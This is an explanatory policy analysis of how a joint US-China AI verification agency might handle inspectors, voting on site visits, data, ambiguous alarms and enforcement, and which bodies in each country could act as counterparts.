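The agency's rules on staff, visits and data would decide much of this, and few of them are neutral between the two founders.

An agency can hire its own inspectors or borrow them from governments. Borrowing favours the United States, which has the most people with frontier experience and could lend them at no cost. China would probably prefer permanent staff because of what happened in Iraq, but experts may not stay. The OPCW normally limits its employees to seven years, and an AI inspector who returned to industry then or sooner would take a lot of knowledge with them.

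The right to refuse individual inspectors would probably favour China. If each founder rejected the other's citizens, the agency would need experts from elsewhere, and many of them would come from American allies such as Britain. If the right were unlimited, Beijing could refuse them too, leaving the agency with very few people who could recognise a violation. In September 2023 Iran legally removed about a third of the IAEA's most experienced inspectors assigned to it. Washington would want a cap on refusals, though the cap might also prevent it from refusing an inspector it distrusted, such as an engineer who used to work for Huawei.

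The power to order a visit matters most at undeclared sites. The agency could choose which declared sites to visit at random, without a vote. For undeclared sites, suppose a council of 21 members decides. Eight members usually side with the United States, six with China, and seven with neither. The third rule in the table resembles the one for challenge inspections in the Chemical Weapons Convention.

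| Rule for ordering a visit | Uncommitted votes Washington needs to inspect a Chinese site | Uncommitted votes Beijing needs to inspect an American site |
|---|---|---|
| Simple majority (11 votes) | 3 of 7 | 5 of 7 |
| Two-thirds (14 votes) | 6 of 7 | 8, so it can't win |
| Visit goes ahead unless three-quarters (16) vote to stop it | None | None |

China asked for a two-thirds rule in the test ban talks, and such a rule would protect it well here. But it would protect the United States completely, because Beijing could not win a contested vote even with every uncommitted member on its side. The chemical treaty's rule treats the two most equally, since neither could gather 16 votes to stop a visit without support from the other's friends. It also exposes both to visits based on flimsy suspicions, so it would need a yearly quota. The council's membership matters as much as the voting rule.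 If most seats went to countries like WAICO's founders, a simple majority could favor China instead.

If the agency stored its data centrally, China would lose more from a list of chips and sites, and the United States more from records of how models were trained and tested. The monitoring centre for the nuclear test ban gives members its raw data, which helps countries with few spy satellites. An AI agency that did the same would give every member both founders' secrets. It could instead leave the records with the companies, keep only digital fingerprints of them at headquarters, and share its conclusions with members. The United States would probably like this arrangement for model records, but it would learn less about Chinese chips than it wants to.

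### After an ambiguous finding

Most alarms would be hard to interpret. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that a site is breaking the rule, and that a check raises an alarm at 80 per cent of sites that are and 10 per cent of sites that aren't. After one alarm, the chance that the site is breaking the rule is

(0.05 × 0.8) ÷ (0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.1) ≈ 0.30.

A second, independent alarm raises the probability of a real violation to about 77 per cent, and a third raises it to about 96 per cent. An agency that accused a country after one alarm would be wrong more often than right. It would do better to report the finding as unresolved, ask for an explanation by a fixed date and repeat the check with a different method.

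The founders would also have to agree on what happens while the agency investigates an accusation. If the limits stay in force until it reaches a conclusion, a country that cheats gains time, which is worth most to the country that is behind, at present China. If the accusing country may suspend its own obligations, the leader, at present the United States, could use a doubtful accusation as an excuse to pull further ahead. A short deadline for the agency's conclusion, perhaps 30 days, would limit both abuses.

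Even a clear finding of a violation would not bring a penalty by itself. The IAEA can refer a violator to the UN Security Council, where the United States and China both have vetoes. The main sanction against either country would be the other's freedom to stop complying, as in a bilateral deal. An agency can make the facts harder to deny, but the two governments would still have to decide how to respond.

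### Who would answer for each government?

An agency, or even a serious bilateral check, needs someone in each capital who understands the models and can give orders to the companies. Asia Society finds an "expertise-authority gap" in both countries, where the people who know how to evaluate models mostly lack authority and the officials with authority can't evaluate them. September's AI talks took place within trade consultations, so trade officials have been the main point of contact so far.

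| | CAISSI (formerly CAISI) | Cyberspace Administration of China | China AI Safety and Development Association |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it is | A unit of the US Commerce Department | China's lead AI regulator | A network of universities, laboratories and think tanks |
| Does it test frontier models? | Yes | Its offices try out models, mainly for banned content | No, but several members do |
| Can it stop a release? | No | Yes, for public services in mainland China | No |

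CAISSI, which tested the Chinese models under its old name, has the deepest testing expertise in the American government, but it is small and its leadership is unsettled. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report from November, puts its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. The White House pushed out one director in April after four days. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reports that Fall, the next director, resigned in July after three months, and that Arvind Raman, who runs its parent agency NIST, took over as acting head.

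The centre is also losing some of its distance from politics. The administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cites the news site The Information. By November the centre had stopped publishing its research, and former officials told the Associated Press that its staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Some critics fear that the White House could soften findings to suit the industry, while others think the move could bring the centre more influence and money. Both could be true from a Chinese negotiator's point of view, since CAISSI might become better able to speak for the government but less believable when it said that an American model had passed.

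Several other American bodies do part of this work. National security agencies lead the classified tests of models' hacking ability under the June 2026 order, which encourages companies to give the government up to 30 days' access before release. The Energy Department has tested Anthropic's models for nuclear risks in a top-secret setting since 2024. In October Trump made Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, his AI czar. Beijing may hesitate to share test results with the American government while an intelligence chief coordinates its AI policy.

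The CAC's filing system gives it the legal power that CAISSI lacks. But its head, Zhuang Rongwen, is also a deputy head of the Communist Party's Propaganda Department, and the agency has no clear authority over military AI or industrial policy. Zhou Hui, a legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, has called China's AI rules fragmented and wants the State Council, the country's cabinet, to have explicit power to suspend extremely risky AI projects.

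The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) is easier for foreigners to talk to. Chinese institutions launched it in February 2025, after the international network of AI safety institutes had started without China. DigiChina's *What do we know about China’s new AI safety institute?* (2025) describes it as a bid to be included. Its founders include Tsinghua University, Shanghai AI Lab and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry. *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on “Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure”* (2026), from Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance, reports that the association gathered more than 70 people in Shanghai in July 2026, some from American and British delegations, to discuss testing and mutual recognition of standards. The institute writes that the association represents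 China in such exchanges, but the association has no authority to negotiate for the government.

Some of its members could do the technical work. In 2025 CAICT tested 15 open-source Chinese coding models and found that people without expertise could get working attack code in 32.7 per cent of attempts. It rated two models high-risk. CAISSI's testers would have plenty to discuss with the study's researchers. Another founding member, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, is on the US Entity List, which would make its participation awkward.

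So neither government has a single body for the other to deal with. Each could appoint one, as the Chemical Weapons Convention requires every member to do. The American one might be an office with a legal right to see companies' test records and the use of CAISI's staff to read them. The Chinese one might be a small team under the State Council that could call on both the CAC and Shanghai AI Lab. Asia Society expects the next year or two to produce expert channels, political oversight and narrow confidence-building measures. The two offices would be useful for all of these even if nobody ever founded a joint agency.
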